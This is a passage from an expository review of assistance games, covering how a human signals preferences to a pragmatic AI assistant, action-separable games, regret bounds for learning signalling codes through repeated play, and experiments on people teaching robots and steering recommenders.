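The ceiling therefore depends on how the assistant counts actions. Suppose shape 2 allowed three nearly identical placements on top and one at the side. An assistant that counted all four separately would expect the human to choose the side only a quarter of the time, and its ceiling would rise from one third to one half. But people may not treat near-duplicates as separate options. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. When a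 second group had two additional, similar routes on the right, 41 percent went left, while the standard Boltzmann model predicted 23 percent. An assistant that counts near-duplicates separately could become more confident than the evidence warrants.

### How equally good actions acquire different meanings

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get past the ceiling by adding two more levels of reasoning. With *b* = 0.2, the four levels are:

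| Level | Who | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human acting alone | Side for shape 1, either placement for shape 2 |
| 1 | Literal assistant | Top after side, side after top |
| 2 | Pedagogic human | Side for shape 1, top for shape 2 |
| 3 | Pragmatic assistant | Side means shape 1, top means shape 2 |

A human who wants shape 1 does the same thing at levels 0 and 2. Her action becomes clear at level 2 because a human who wants shape 2 stops using it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example with the same structure. A robot learns whether it may cross the grass by watching someone walk. She has to use the pavement if grass is forbidden, but can use either if it is allowed. A pedagogic human crosses the grass when she can, to show that it is allowed.

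The reasoning stops at the step from level 1 to level 2 if the literal assistant always chooses its best reply. A human who wants shape 1 then gets 0 wherever she puts her block, and one who wants shape 2 gets 2 wherever she puts hers, so the human who wants shape 2 still has no reason to prefer the top.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore make the literal assistant slightly noisy, using the Boltzmann model, so it sometimes chooses the worse reply. With β = 1, it replies to a side placement with another side placement 34 percent of the time. It replies to a top placement with another top placement only 12 percent of the time, because it is then sure of shape 2. The human's expected payoffs are no longer tied:

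| Human wants | Value of side | Value of top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Shape 2 | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She now has a strict preference in both cases. A pragmatic assistant that expects this becomes certain of shape 1 when it sees a block at the side, however unlikely it thought shape 1 beforehand.

Linguists use similar steps to explain why "some" often suggests "not all". Schwarz's *RSA vs IBR* starts with a speaker who picks any true statement. If only some students passed, she must say "some", but if all passed, she can say either "some" or "all". With even priors, a literal listener who hears "some" is two-thirds sure that not all passed, the same figure as the block game's ceiling at *b* = 0.5. The next speaker wants the listener to believe the truth as strongly as possible, so she says "all" whenever all passed.

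That speaker needs no noise in the listener, because any change in the listener's belief matters to her. In an assistance game, the human benefits only if the assistant acts differently, and noise in the assistant lets a small change in its belief affect its actions.

### When the difference is too small to notice

The size of the human's incentive depends on how much noise she imagines. The next table keeps *b* at 0.2 and assumes the human also follows the Boltzmann model. Its last column gives the β she would need in order to choose the top at least 95 percent of the time when she wants shape 2. A larger β means she responds to smaller differences in payoff.

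| Literal assistant's β | Advantage of top for shape 2 | Human's β needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | about 1,200 |
| 20 | 0.000003 | about 900,000 |

An extremely noisy assistant hardly responds to what it has learned, while a nearly perfect one almost always replies as it would without noise. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if *b* is below one third, the β the human needs grows exponentially as the assistant's noise shrinks. If *b* is above one third, the literal assistant already chooses the side when the human does, so a human who wants shape 2 has a clear reason to choose the top.

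A very low prior causes problems even when the noise is moderate. If *b* is 0.01 and the assistant's β is 1, the advantage of the top is only 0.017, and the human needs a β of about 170.

Both parties work out what the actions mean by imagining a noisy assistant, but the pragmatic assistant doesn't have to be noisy. Once the human expects the pragmatic assistant's actual replies, the right placement beats the wrong one by 2 for either shape. The code is therefore easy to keep using, even when it is hard to find by reasoning about small differences.

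### Action-separable games

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that an action has pedagogic leverage toward a preference if it is a best action for a pedagogic human with that preference and for no other. A game is action-separable, at a given state and belief, if two conditions hold in the limit of perfect rationality:

- Every preference has its own set of best actions, and none of these sets overlap.
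- After any of these actions, an assistant that knew θ could still achieve the full-information payoff, which is the most the pair could expect if both had known θ from the start.

When the second condition holds, signaling does not reduce the team's performance. The condition compares the human's action with what a pair who both know the goal could do, which may differ from what she would do alone. In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, a cook who wants a sandwich signals this by waiting while the robot prepares the meat. They call waiting suboptimal in isolation, but the sandwich needs three units of ingredients and the pair can prepare two per turn, so it takes two turns whether or not she waits in the first.

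The theorem states that, in an action-separable game, the pedagogic human and the pragmatic assistant have an optimal joint policy for all the remaining steps. The proof is short:

1. The human takes one of the best actions for her preference. Since no other preference shares it, the assistant becomes certain of θ.
2. From then on, the two act as an informed pair. The signal sacrificed nothing, so they achieve the full-information payoff.
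3. This holds for every preference the human might have. No joint policy can do better than full information allows, so theirs is optimal.

Unlike most proofs of optimality, this one doesn't have to compare the joint policy with alternatives. The full-information payoff is an upper limit whatever signaling code the human and AI use, and they reach it. Their joint policy is therefore team-optimal, not just person-by-person optimal.

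An algorithm called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response checks the two conditions. It works out how a human acting alone would behave, what a literal assistant would infer from each action and how it would reply with some noise. It then lists the best actions for each preference and rejects the game if two lists overlap or if any listed action sacrifices payoff. The running time grows in proportion to

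|Θ| × |*A*<sub>H</sub>| × |*A*<sub>A</sub>|.

With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, that product is 1,000, compared with 10<sup>20</sup> joint policies. The algorithm also uses the full-information payoffs. In a long game, computing them requires ordinary planning for each preference, but not planning over beliefs, because θ is known.

The human and the assistant can reach the same code by doing this calculation separately, provided they agree on how a human acts without an assistant and how much noise to assume. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proved a similar result for a method of training game-playing agents. Each agent interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed starting policy, and agents with the same starting policy and noise level converge on the same new policy. With ordinary training, each pair of agents can develop its own conventions.

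### Where the condition fails

The left/right game, in which going right loses 0.4, isn't action-separable. If the assistant already knew which of two preferences the human has, she would go left under either one, and the pair would earn 1. To signal her preference to an assistant that doesn't know it, she must go right under one of them, and the pair then earns only 0.6.

The level-by-level construction doesn't produce a code there either. A human acting alone goes left whichever preference she has, and a mistaken move right is equally likely under both, so the literal assistant learns nothing from either move. The pedagogic human therefore goes left too, and the pair stays at 0.5, even though either code would earn 0.8.

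Removing the 0.4 loss would let both codes achieve the full payoff of 1, but this isn't enough, because a human acting alone would then have no preference between left and right, whether she wanted A or B. Without a link between action and preference at level 0, the higher levels have no starting point. The red and blue buttons described by Fisac and colleagues have the same problem if nobody already associates the buttons with objects. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the human acting alone to a focal point, a solution that people choose because it stands out. The block game has a focal point because only one placement suits shape 1.

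A game is also not action-separable if two preferences share a best action. An action-separable game therefore needs at least as many human actions as preferences. To prove that good codes are hard to compute, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use games with fewer actions than preferences, which are never action-separable.

Sharing a signal doesn't always lower the payoff. The cook who uses a bowl or a plate to request one of two trays can get any of the six dishes made, because the dishes that share a signal also share a tray. She reaches the full-information payoff without revealing exactly which dish she wants, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave shared signals to future work, along with an algorithm that would narrow down the preferences over several steps.

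### An earlier solution without the condition

In 2017, Fisac and colleagues proposed a more general method. They looked for a rule for the human's actions and a way for the assistant to interpret them that were consistent with each other, instead of stopping after a fixed number of levels. The human follows the Boltzmann model, and the payoff she expects from an action depends on what the assistant will believe after seeing it. A solution is a fixed point, where her action probabilities lead the assistant to beliefs that produce those same probabilities.

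They worked backward from the last step and found a fixed point for each state and belief. In a kitchen with four possible recipes, they compared the result with a literal robot and a cook who ignored what it was learning:

| Cook's β | Correct meals, literal pair | Correct meals, pragmatic–pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

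With β = 2.5, the pragmatic–pedagogic pair did about as well as a literal pair whose cook never made a mistake. At β = 1, the cook was so erratic that the new interpretation helped little.

The soup example resembles the block game. The cook loses nothing by pausing, and the pause is informative because a cook who wanted salad would have done something else.

Fisac and colleagues' method, unlike the one-round method, can handle games in which signaling means giving up some payoff, but it still requires planning over beliefs. There may also be several fixed points, and they left open how a person and a robot would settle on the same one. The one-round method gets a single answer by always starting from the human acting alone, but it guarantees an optimal answer only if the game is action-separable.

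### How far two shapes can be generalized

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by calculation, on the two-shape game. That game is even easier than it looks, because the pragmatic assistant puts its block at the side whatever the human does. Shape 1 needs a block there, and so does shape 2 once she has used the top. An assistant that ignored her action could do the same and earn the full payoff of 2, if she knew its rule. No other joint policy is optimal, so the pair doesn't have to choose between equally good signaling codes. Knowing θ would help the assistant only if more blocks followed.

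The human and the assistant have to agree on their level of reasoning. If *b* is 0.2 and the human still tosses a coin for shape 2, a pragmatic assistant averages 1.2, less than the literal assistant's 1.6. Milli and Dragan study this risk in other games.

In a larger building task, one action can't identify the goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the style of Minecraft with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, too many to list, and just over 20,000 possible actions. They trained an assistant to respond to a fixed model of a human builder, so it could learn the goal gradually from many actions. The assistant built about 27 percent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the simulated human placed or broke from 200 to 158.

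More than one round of reasoning may also help in larger games. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on hints between players. They compared how often played cards failed with the rate expected if hints conveyed only their literal content. For agents trained by the method of Hu and colleagues, the difference grew from 1.6 percentage points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth.

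People may not find a code even when using it would sacrifice nothing and one round of reasoning would be enough to find it. Asherov, Fox and Katzir (2021), in *Reference games and the nature of exhaustification*, discuss experiments in which a listener must work out which of three pictures a one-word message refers to. In their restatement of the task, one crate is empty, one holds a banana, and one holds a banana and an apple. "Banana" should mean the crate with only a banana, because "apple" would identify the crate with both. In two experiments, 96 and 75 percent of participants drew the equivalent inference.

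Now suppose the crates hold a pear, a pear and a banana, and a banana and an apple. A literal listener who hears "banana" considers the last two equally likely. One round of pedagogic reasoning still gives each crate its own word, with "pear" for the first, "banana" for the second and "apple" for the third. The game is action-separable because the words are free. Even so, only 52 percent of participants chose the middle crate for "banana". They were interpreting messages, whereas the person in an assistance game has to choose the signal and expect the assistant to understand it.

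## Learning a code through repeated interaction

A human and an assistant who can't work out the same code in advance may learn one by playing many times, but trial and error can settle on a bad code. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) tested standard learning algorithms on games in which a sender with private information sends a signal and a receiver responds. The algorithms reliably settled on strict equilibria, in which each party has exactly one best choice in every situation. In some of these, the sender sends the same signal whatever she knows. When a game had several strict equilibria, the outcome could depend on where the algorithms started.

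Silence in the left/right game is also a strict equilibrium when only one human in five wants B.

### The repeated game and assistance regret

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed learning algorithms whose results they could compare with the best joint policy. Their game lasts *T* rounds, and the preferences for all rounds are fixed before play begins. In each round:

1. The human sees that round's θ and acts.
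2. The assistant sees her action, but not θ, and responds.
3. Both see the payoff, which is between 0 and 1.

The assistant never learns θ, so it can't tell what reward a different response would have earned. The human knows θ and can work this out for every pair of actions.

Assistance regret compares the pair's total payoff with a fraction α of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned on the same preferences:

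α × max<sub>π<sub>H</sub>, π<sub>A</sub></sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *r*(π<sub>H</sub>, π<sub>A</sub>; θ<sub>*t*</sub>) − Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *r*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the payoff they actually received in round *t*. Suppose a pair plays the left/right game for 1,000 rounds, with each preference occurring 500 times. Silence earns 500 and either code earns 800, so with α = 1 a silent pair has a regret of 300. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

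The algorithms use α = 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.632, because efficient algorithms can't guarantee a larger fraction under standard assumptions. In the left/right game, staying silent already achieves at least this fraction once payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the players will learn to signal.

### Why an extra action pair helps less and less

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues begin with an imaginary planner that controls both parties. It describes the assistant's rule as a set of action pairs, with one pair for each human action. "Right means B", for example, is the set {(left, A), (right, B)}. A human who replies as well as possible picks the best pair in the set, so the set's value for preference θ is

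*V*<sub>θ</sub>(*S*) = max<sub>(*a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>) in *S*</sub> *r*(*a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>; θ).

This function is submodular, which means that adding a pair to a set never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set. Suppose a dish is worth 0.9 with chopped onion, 0.7 with chopped leek and 0.6 with whole carrot. Chopped leek adds 0.7 if the cook has no other option, only 0.1 if she already has the carrot, and nothing if she also has the onion.

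The planner uses a method from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (2023) to turn the choice of a set into a search without false peaks:

1. For each human action, give every possible response a weight, so that the weights add up to one.
2. Score the weights with a concave stand-in for *V*. For a given θ, rank all action pairs from best to worst, with payoffs *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and weights *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The score is Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*v*<sub>*k*</sub> − *v*<sub>*k*+1</sub>) min{1, *y*<sub>1</sub> + … + *y*<sub>*k*</sub>}, where the payoff after the last one counts as 0.
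3. After each round, adjust the weights toward ones that would have scored better.
4. Turn the weights into an actual rule by drawing one response for each human action at random.

In the left/right game, both codes and the weights halfway between them score 0.8, so the dip between the codes has disappeared. Learning also no longer gets stuck at silence, because moving even a little weight from "A after right" to "B after right" raises the score.

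The stand-in can be too optimistic. If the planner draws each response separately from the halfway weights, it is equally likely to get the code "always A" or "always B", and the average is 0.65. This average is higher than the 0.3 the pair earned when both tossed private coins, because the planner lets the human reply to the rule that was drawn.

The random draw preserves at least 1 − 1/*e* of the score. Suppose *n* human actions could each lead to a good response for some preference, and each of those responses has weight 1/*n*. The draw misses them all with probability (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most 1/*e*.

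### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

In the actual game, nobody controls both parties. The human can run the planner herself, because its only input is the past preferences, and she takes the actions it assigns her. The assistant doesn't see the plan, so it has to learn its part from the payoffs.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues split the regret by adding and subtracting what the complete plan would have earned:

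regret = (α × best total − plan's total) + (plan's total − actual total).

The first bracketed term is the planner's own regret, and the second is the loss from poor coordination. While the plan stays the same, the human's rule is fixed, so the assistant can learn which response works best after each of her actions. When the plan changes, some of what it has learned becomes wrong. The coordination loss is therefore at most the assistant's tracking regret, which is its shortfall against a benchmark that can switch to a new rule whenever the plan changes.

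The human should therefore rarely change her code, and the assistant should adjust quickly when she does. The planner's optimization method usually keeps its current weights, and the planner reuses the same random numbers in every draw, so unchanged weights always produce the same code. For a fixed number of actions, the planner changes plans only about √*T* times, ignoring logarithmic factors. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action, and each learner keeps some weight on every response so that it can return to a response that did badly earlier.

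The human sticks to the plan even when the assistant makes mistakes. If the plan is for her to go right when she wants B, she keeps going right even after the assistant serves A. In the left/right game, a pair that moves from silence to signaling this way earns less reward at first, but her persistence gives the assistant a consistent signal to learn from.

### How fast they learn

An assistant that follows *S* changes of plan over *T* rounds has a tracking regret of roughly √(*TS*). With about √*T* changes, this regret is about *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. To halve their average regret per round, the pair must play about 16 times as many rounds.

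The human and the assistant can learn faster if the human can announce each new code. Before the game, they need to share a random string of human actions that serves as an alarm, and a table that assigns a sequence of human actions to every possible assistant rule. To announce a new code, the human performs the alarm and then the sequence for the new rule. The assistant always checks her latest actions for the alarm.

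With ten actions each and a million rounds, the alarm is 12 actions long and the rule takes another 10, one for each response. The pair may earn nothing during those 22 rounds because she is ignoring her preferences. The alarm is long enough that she has at most a one-in-a-million chance of performing it by accident during the game.

Regret then grows as √*T*, and halving the average regret per round takes only about four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no pair can guarantee slower growth. In their example, the human has only one action and the assistant must guess the outcomes of a slightly biased coin. However, the proof uses α = 1, and random guessing in that game already earns more than 63 percent of the best payoff.

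The rates give little indication of how soon a real pair would do well. If the unstated constants in the bounds are 1 and each party has two actions, the guaranteed average regret falls below 0.1 after about 240 million rounds with the table and 2 trillion without it. These are worst-case figures, so a pair could learn much sooner.

The table also brings back part of the original problem, since the human and the AI need an agreed code for announcing codes. But the table doesn't depend on the payoffs, so a manufacturer could supply a single table that works for all games with the same actions.

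Whether √*T* regret is possible without prior agreement is an open question. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, 2026) achieves that rate in a related problem where several devices share radio channels. Two devices on the same channel both get nothing, and a device that gets nothing can't tell whether the channel was bad or another device was using it. Researchers had conjectured that regret in this problem must grow at least as fast as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. In Gan's solution, one device privately picks a row of a public table and conveys the row's number through deliberate collisions. The devices don't need shared random numbers, but they still have to agree on the table in advance.

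### When preferences react to past play

All these guarantees require the preferences to be fixed in advance. Suppose instead that an adversary who knows the pair's algorithms chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. The human has only *N* − 1 actions to distinguish *N* preferences. The actions serve only as signals, and the pair earns 1 if the assistant names the right preference.

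Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the adversary can hold the pair to an average of 1/2:

1. The human and the assistant randomize separately, so her choice of signal doesn't depend on how the assistant will happen to read it in that round.
2. To have more than an even chance of success with some preference, she needs a signal that the assistant reads as that preference more than half the time.
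3. A signal can have only one such reading, so *N* − 1 signals can cover at most *N* − 1 preferences.
4. The adversary chooses a preference that is left over.

In hindsight, a fixed code that gives up only the rarest preference would have been right in at least (*N* − 1)/*N* of the rounds. The regret per round is therefore at least

(*N* − 1)/*N* − 1/2 = (*N* − 2)/(2*N*),

which is 1/6 with three preferences and 0.4 with ten. With five or more, the pair can't reach even 63 percent of the best payoff.

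A shared coin that the adversary couldn't see would solve this problem. The pair could use it to pick a different preference to give up each round and would be right with probability (*N* − 1)/*N* whatever the adversary chose.

People's preferences change in response to past events, as when someone who had soup yesterday wants salad today. These changes are unlikely to be the most damaging ones possible, so learning may still work, but the proofs that assume fixed preferences don't cover this case.

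### When the assistant commits first

The assistant can avoid the need for a code by announcing its policy before the human acts. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies this arrangement.

| | Repeated assistance game | Interactive inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | May change every round | Stays the same |
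| Who goes first | Human | Assistant, which announces its policy |
| What the assistant sees | Her action and the payoff | Her reply, but not the payoff |
| What the human does | Follows the planner | Makes her best reply |

In the main example, a person moves a cart through a grid of rooms to collect three rewards. Only she knows where the rewards are, and the assistant decides which doors to unlock. Since she knows the layout before she moves, she doesn't have to guess how the assistant will interpret her. Her route is informative because she chose it over the alternatives.

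If the assistant could arrange any probabilities of moving between places, a single well-chosen layout could reveal all the human's rewards, up to their scale and an added constant. Suppose the worst place is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and the assistant guesses that a third is worth 0.3. It offers her a choice between going to the third place for certain and a lottery with a 30 percent chance of the best place and a 70 percent chance of the worst. If she chooses the third place, it is worth at least 0.3. If she chooses the lottery when offered the same choice elsewhere, the third place is worth at most 0.3. Together, the two choices would confirm the guess, but she would be indifferent both times, so the test depends on how she breaks ties. The assistant also needs the right guess to design the test, so it can only use the test to check a guess.

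The assistant can look for a good policy by picking any rewards consistent with the human's replies so far, committing to the best policy for those rewards, and ruling out any rewards that her next reply contradicts. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the assistant's average regret goes to zero if the human replies optimally, breaks ties at random, and always has some optimal reply that would reveal a harmful wrong guess. In simulations, the assistant learned much more from watching her in new mazes than in the same maze repeatedly, even when she made mistakes.

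A skilled human may hide the assistant's errors by compensating for them. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "curse of expertise". If other drivers always avoid a collision when a self-driving car changes lanes too aggressively, the maneuver looks safe. In the paper's hardest case, the human can bring the payoff close to its maximum after any action that isn't already near the ideal one, so almost everything the assistant tries looks equally good. The number of rounds it needs then grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the payoff. In other games, the human's responses make learning much easier. For example, a delivery robot can learn quickly by copying a human who finishes whatever it leaves undone.

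### What the repeated game leaves out

In the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied, each party acts once per round, and the preference may change from one round to the next. This setup doesn't cover a long task with one fixed preference, such as building a house in the game that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, or an assistant with private information of its own. The assistant must also see a payoff after every round, which in practice might mean asking the person for a rating.

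The human's part is more demanding than the assistant's. Any assistant algorithm with the best possible tracking regret will achieve the *T*<sup>3/4</sup> rate, but the human has to run the planner, follow it exactly, and keep using a code while the assistant misreads it.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person knows what she wants. She repeatedly suggests one of several options, a robot chooses one, and only she sees the reward. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, and she suggests the same option again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. This rule is poor for someone acting alone, because she keeps abandoning good options after a single bad result. But a robot that knows her rule can infer the previous reward exactly from each suggestion, so together they can do as well as the best learner that sees the rewards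 directly.

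## Whether people signal as the theory assumes

The person in the assistive bandit, who doesn't yet know what she wants, breaks one of three assumptions that optimal signaling makes about the human:

- She knows θ.
- She knows how the assistant will interpret each action she might take.
- She chooses her actions partly for their effect on the assistant's belief.

Fisac and colleagues explicitly assume that the human can work out the robot's current belief, or infer it from what the robot does, and they treat her errors as random noise in her choices. In experiments, people change their behavior to teach, but not always as the models predict. An assistant designed for more teaching than people provide can do worse than one designed for none.

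### Teaching versus doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people carrying out a task with people who were also showing someone else how to do it. In the first experiment, 59 participants moved around a grid with three possible goals, and the researchers told them which goal held the reward. One group earned a bonus for reaching it, while the other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching their moves.

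People could often reach a goal by several equally short routes, some of which ruled out the other goals sooner. For two of the goals, the teaching group took the more informative route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The researchers' model predicted no difference for the third goal, but the teaching group swerved more often there too.

In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid with tiles in three colors. Each color was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible preferences. People who only had to reach the goal went there directly. Those who were teaching wandered across several safe colors and sometimes looped back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who only had to reach the goal.

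Both groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't reduce the score. The experiment therefore shows that people signal when doing so loses them no points, as in an action-separable game, but not whether they would give up points to signal.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, studied a game in which signaling could reduce the score. Each step took away 1 point and each dangerous tile took away 10, and people had to show an observer that certain tiles let them jump over danger. They could make this clearer with extra or risky jumps. Only a model in which people plan for the observer's beliefs predicted what participants did, which suggests that people will give up some points to teach.

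The same researchers showed the 464 demonstrations from the colored grid to new participants, who judged which colors were safe. The teaching group's demonstrations raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, although it raised their confidence about as much as the teaching group's demonstrations did. A standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning also learned more from the teaching group, even though it assumes that nobody is teaching.

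In these experiments, the researchers told people what the preference was and asked them to convey it to another person. Someone using software usually gets no such instructions.

### Steering a recommender

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adapt to software that learns from them. The 657 participants in their analysis used a music player for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the aim was to learn what the general public likes. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing about how it worked. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behavior between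 groups came from what people believed.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who thought listening time mattered most rated 6.4. People who had heard nothing about the algorithm fell in between, presumably because they already assumed that music services use likes.

People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They may have given up some enjoyment to tell the algorithm more about their taste.

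A desire to please the experimenters doesn't fully explain these results. People who heard that listening time mattered used fewer likes and dislikes, for example, although nobody had mentioned likes to them. But if people rate songs to steer an algorithm, as the theory assumes, information about how it works should matter more to those who expect recommendations from it. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, and suggest that people may have relied on habits from other services.

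In a survey afterward, about 47 percent of participants described steering the services they normally use. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied considerably between sessions. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated to hear more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they feared getting too many similar ones. A recommender that assumes people like exactly the songs they enjoy would infer the wrong preferences in both cases.

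Another participant tried to be unpredictable so that YouTube couldn't pigeonhole them. Hiding a preference makes little sense with a competent assistant that shares the person's goal, but a commercial recommender may not share it.

The songs were random, so the experiment can't show whether any of this steering would have worked. People adapted to how they thought the algorithm read their actions, but the theory makes the stronger assumption that they know how it reads them.

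### When the assistant misjudges the human

If some people teach and others don't, an assistant can go wrong in two ways. A literal assistant may miss a lesson, and a pragmatic one may see a lesson where there isn't one. Milli and Dragan proved that the second mistake is never the better one to make, whatever the game. In the block game, with a probability of 0.2 that the human wants shape 1, the four possible pairs do as follows:

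| Human | Assistant | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 1.2 |

A literal human here is one who ignores what the assistant might learn. The order is the same in every game with a shared payoff, apart from ties, and the proof takes one step for each pair of neighboring rows:

1. The pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic human, so a literal one can't do better with her.
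2. The pedagogic human chooses her actions to suit a literal assistant, so she does at least as well with it as a literal human does.
3. The literal assistant is the best response to a literal human, so a pragmatic one can't do better with her.

The literal assistant is therefore the safer choice if the designer cares about the worst case. Its performance is lowest when the human is also literal, and a pragmatic assistant would do no better with that human.

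If a fraction *q* of people are pedagogic, the pragmatic assistant averages 1.2 + 0.8*q* in the block game and the literal one averages 1.6, so the pragmatic assistant does better on average if more than half of people are pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan then had both assistants use people's routes across the colored grid to guess which of the eight preferences each person had. The pragmatic assistant was more accurate with simulated teachers. The literal assistant did slightly better with real people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic assistant did worst with people who weren't trying to teach.

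One reason is that people differ. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70 percent of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 percent, which was still higher than the literal assistant's nearly unchanged accuracy. Real people must therefore also depart from the model in other ways.

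A model that predicted people's actions better didn't help the pragmatic assistant. Milli and Dragan use a small example to explain how this can happen. Put in terms of a kitchen, three cooks want soup and six want salad, but the robot assumes both goals are equally common. Two of the soup cooks start with an onion and the third waits, while four of the salad cooks start with spinach and the other two wait.

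In an accurate model, both kinds of cook wait one time in three, so a pause leaves the robot's belief in salad at 50 percent. In a less accurate model, salad cooks wait two times in three, so a pause raises that belief to 67 percent. The higher figure is correct, since two of the three cooks who waited wanted salad, but only because the model's error cancels the error in the robot's prior.

### Whether a pragmatic assistant leaves people more control

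Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that even if a pragmatic assistant has the wrong model of the human, it responds more to what she does than a literal one, and so gives her more control over the outcome. In the block game, a literal assistant that initially assigns shape 1 a low probability builds shape 2 whatever she does, while a pragmatic one lets her get either shape.

But she can use that control only if she knows the code. A literal human who wants shape 2 puts her block at the side half the time. When she does, the pragmatic assistant builds the wrong shape.

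The human may learn from such mistakes. Suppose the pair plays *T* rounds with a new shape each time, and she learns to signal shape 2 with the top after *n* rounds. With a pragmatic assistant they earn 1.2*n* + 2(*T* − *n*), and with a literal one they earn 1.6*T* whether or not she changes. They earn more with the pragmatic assistant if she learns the signal in fewer than half the rounds.

The evidence can't settle the dispute yet. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested no human participants, and the people whose routes Milli and Dragan analyzed never saw how a robot responded. A better test would have people work with both kinds of assistant for many rounds, including some in which the assistant starts with a badly mistaken belief. It would measure how many people teach from the start, how quickly the others adapt after a misunderstanding, and how often each person gets what they wanted.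 The case for a pragmatic assistant is strong if people adapt within a few rounds, but a literal one is safer if they mostly keep their old habits.

Milli and Dragan suggest making assistants easier to teach instead of making them assume more about the teacher. A simpler assistant might do better if people can predict how it will respond.

### Showing people the robot's code

Even a person who wants to inform the assistant can fail if she doesn't know how it interprets her actions. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, had people use a joystick to guide a robot arm toward a soup can or a notepad. Once the robot had inferred the target, it could help move the arm there. Pointing straight at the target worked, but the robot recognized the target sooner if the person exaggerated by pointing away from the other object.

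The study split its 27 participants evenly among three methods. One group had to learn the code by trial and error. Another read online workers' descriptions of it. For the third, the robot demonstrated the code while helping. It guessed the target and moved the arm in the direction that would have been the clearest joystick signal for that target, without straying too far from an efficient path.

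Jonnavittula and Losey counted an attempt as successful if the person completed the task with fewer joystick inputs than the average user. Demonstration worked better than trial and error at all three placements of the objects, and better than written instructions at the two placements where the objects were closer together. It also worked better than both when the code was arbitrary, with small side-to-side movements meaning "open the drawer" and large ones meaning "get the soup can".

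Eight of the nine people in the demonstration group picked up the code within one or two interactions. The ninth pushed the joystick the other way to cancel the robot's guidance. The researchers argue on theoretical grounds that demonstration limits the total number of wrong inputs, while the number keeps growing under trial and error. Their argument assumes that people imitate what the robot shows them, which the ninth person did not do.

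There was no clear evidence that people still used the code when the objects were rearranged. The robot's confidence in the right target rose by only 2 to 4 percent under all three methods. But the robot gave no help in that part of the study, so participants had little reason to signal.

Demonstrations may also convey some messages poorly. In a cooperative teaching game, *Show or Tell?* found that demonstrations were less likely than verbal explanations to convey nuance, although they suffered less when teacher and learner perceived their surroundings differently.

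### People who are still learning what they want

A person can't signal a preference she hasn't discovered yet. In the assistive bandit, she learns what she likes from the rewards, while the assistant sees only what she asks for. Chan and colleagues show that it matters a great deal whether the assistant knows she is still learning.

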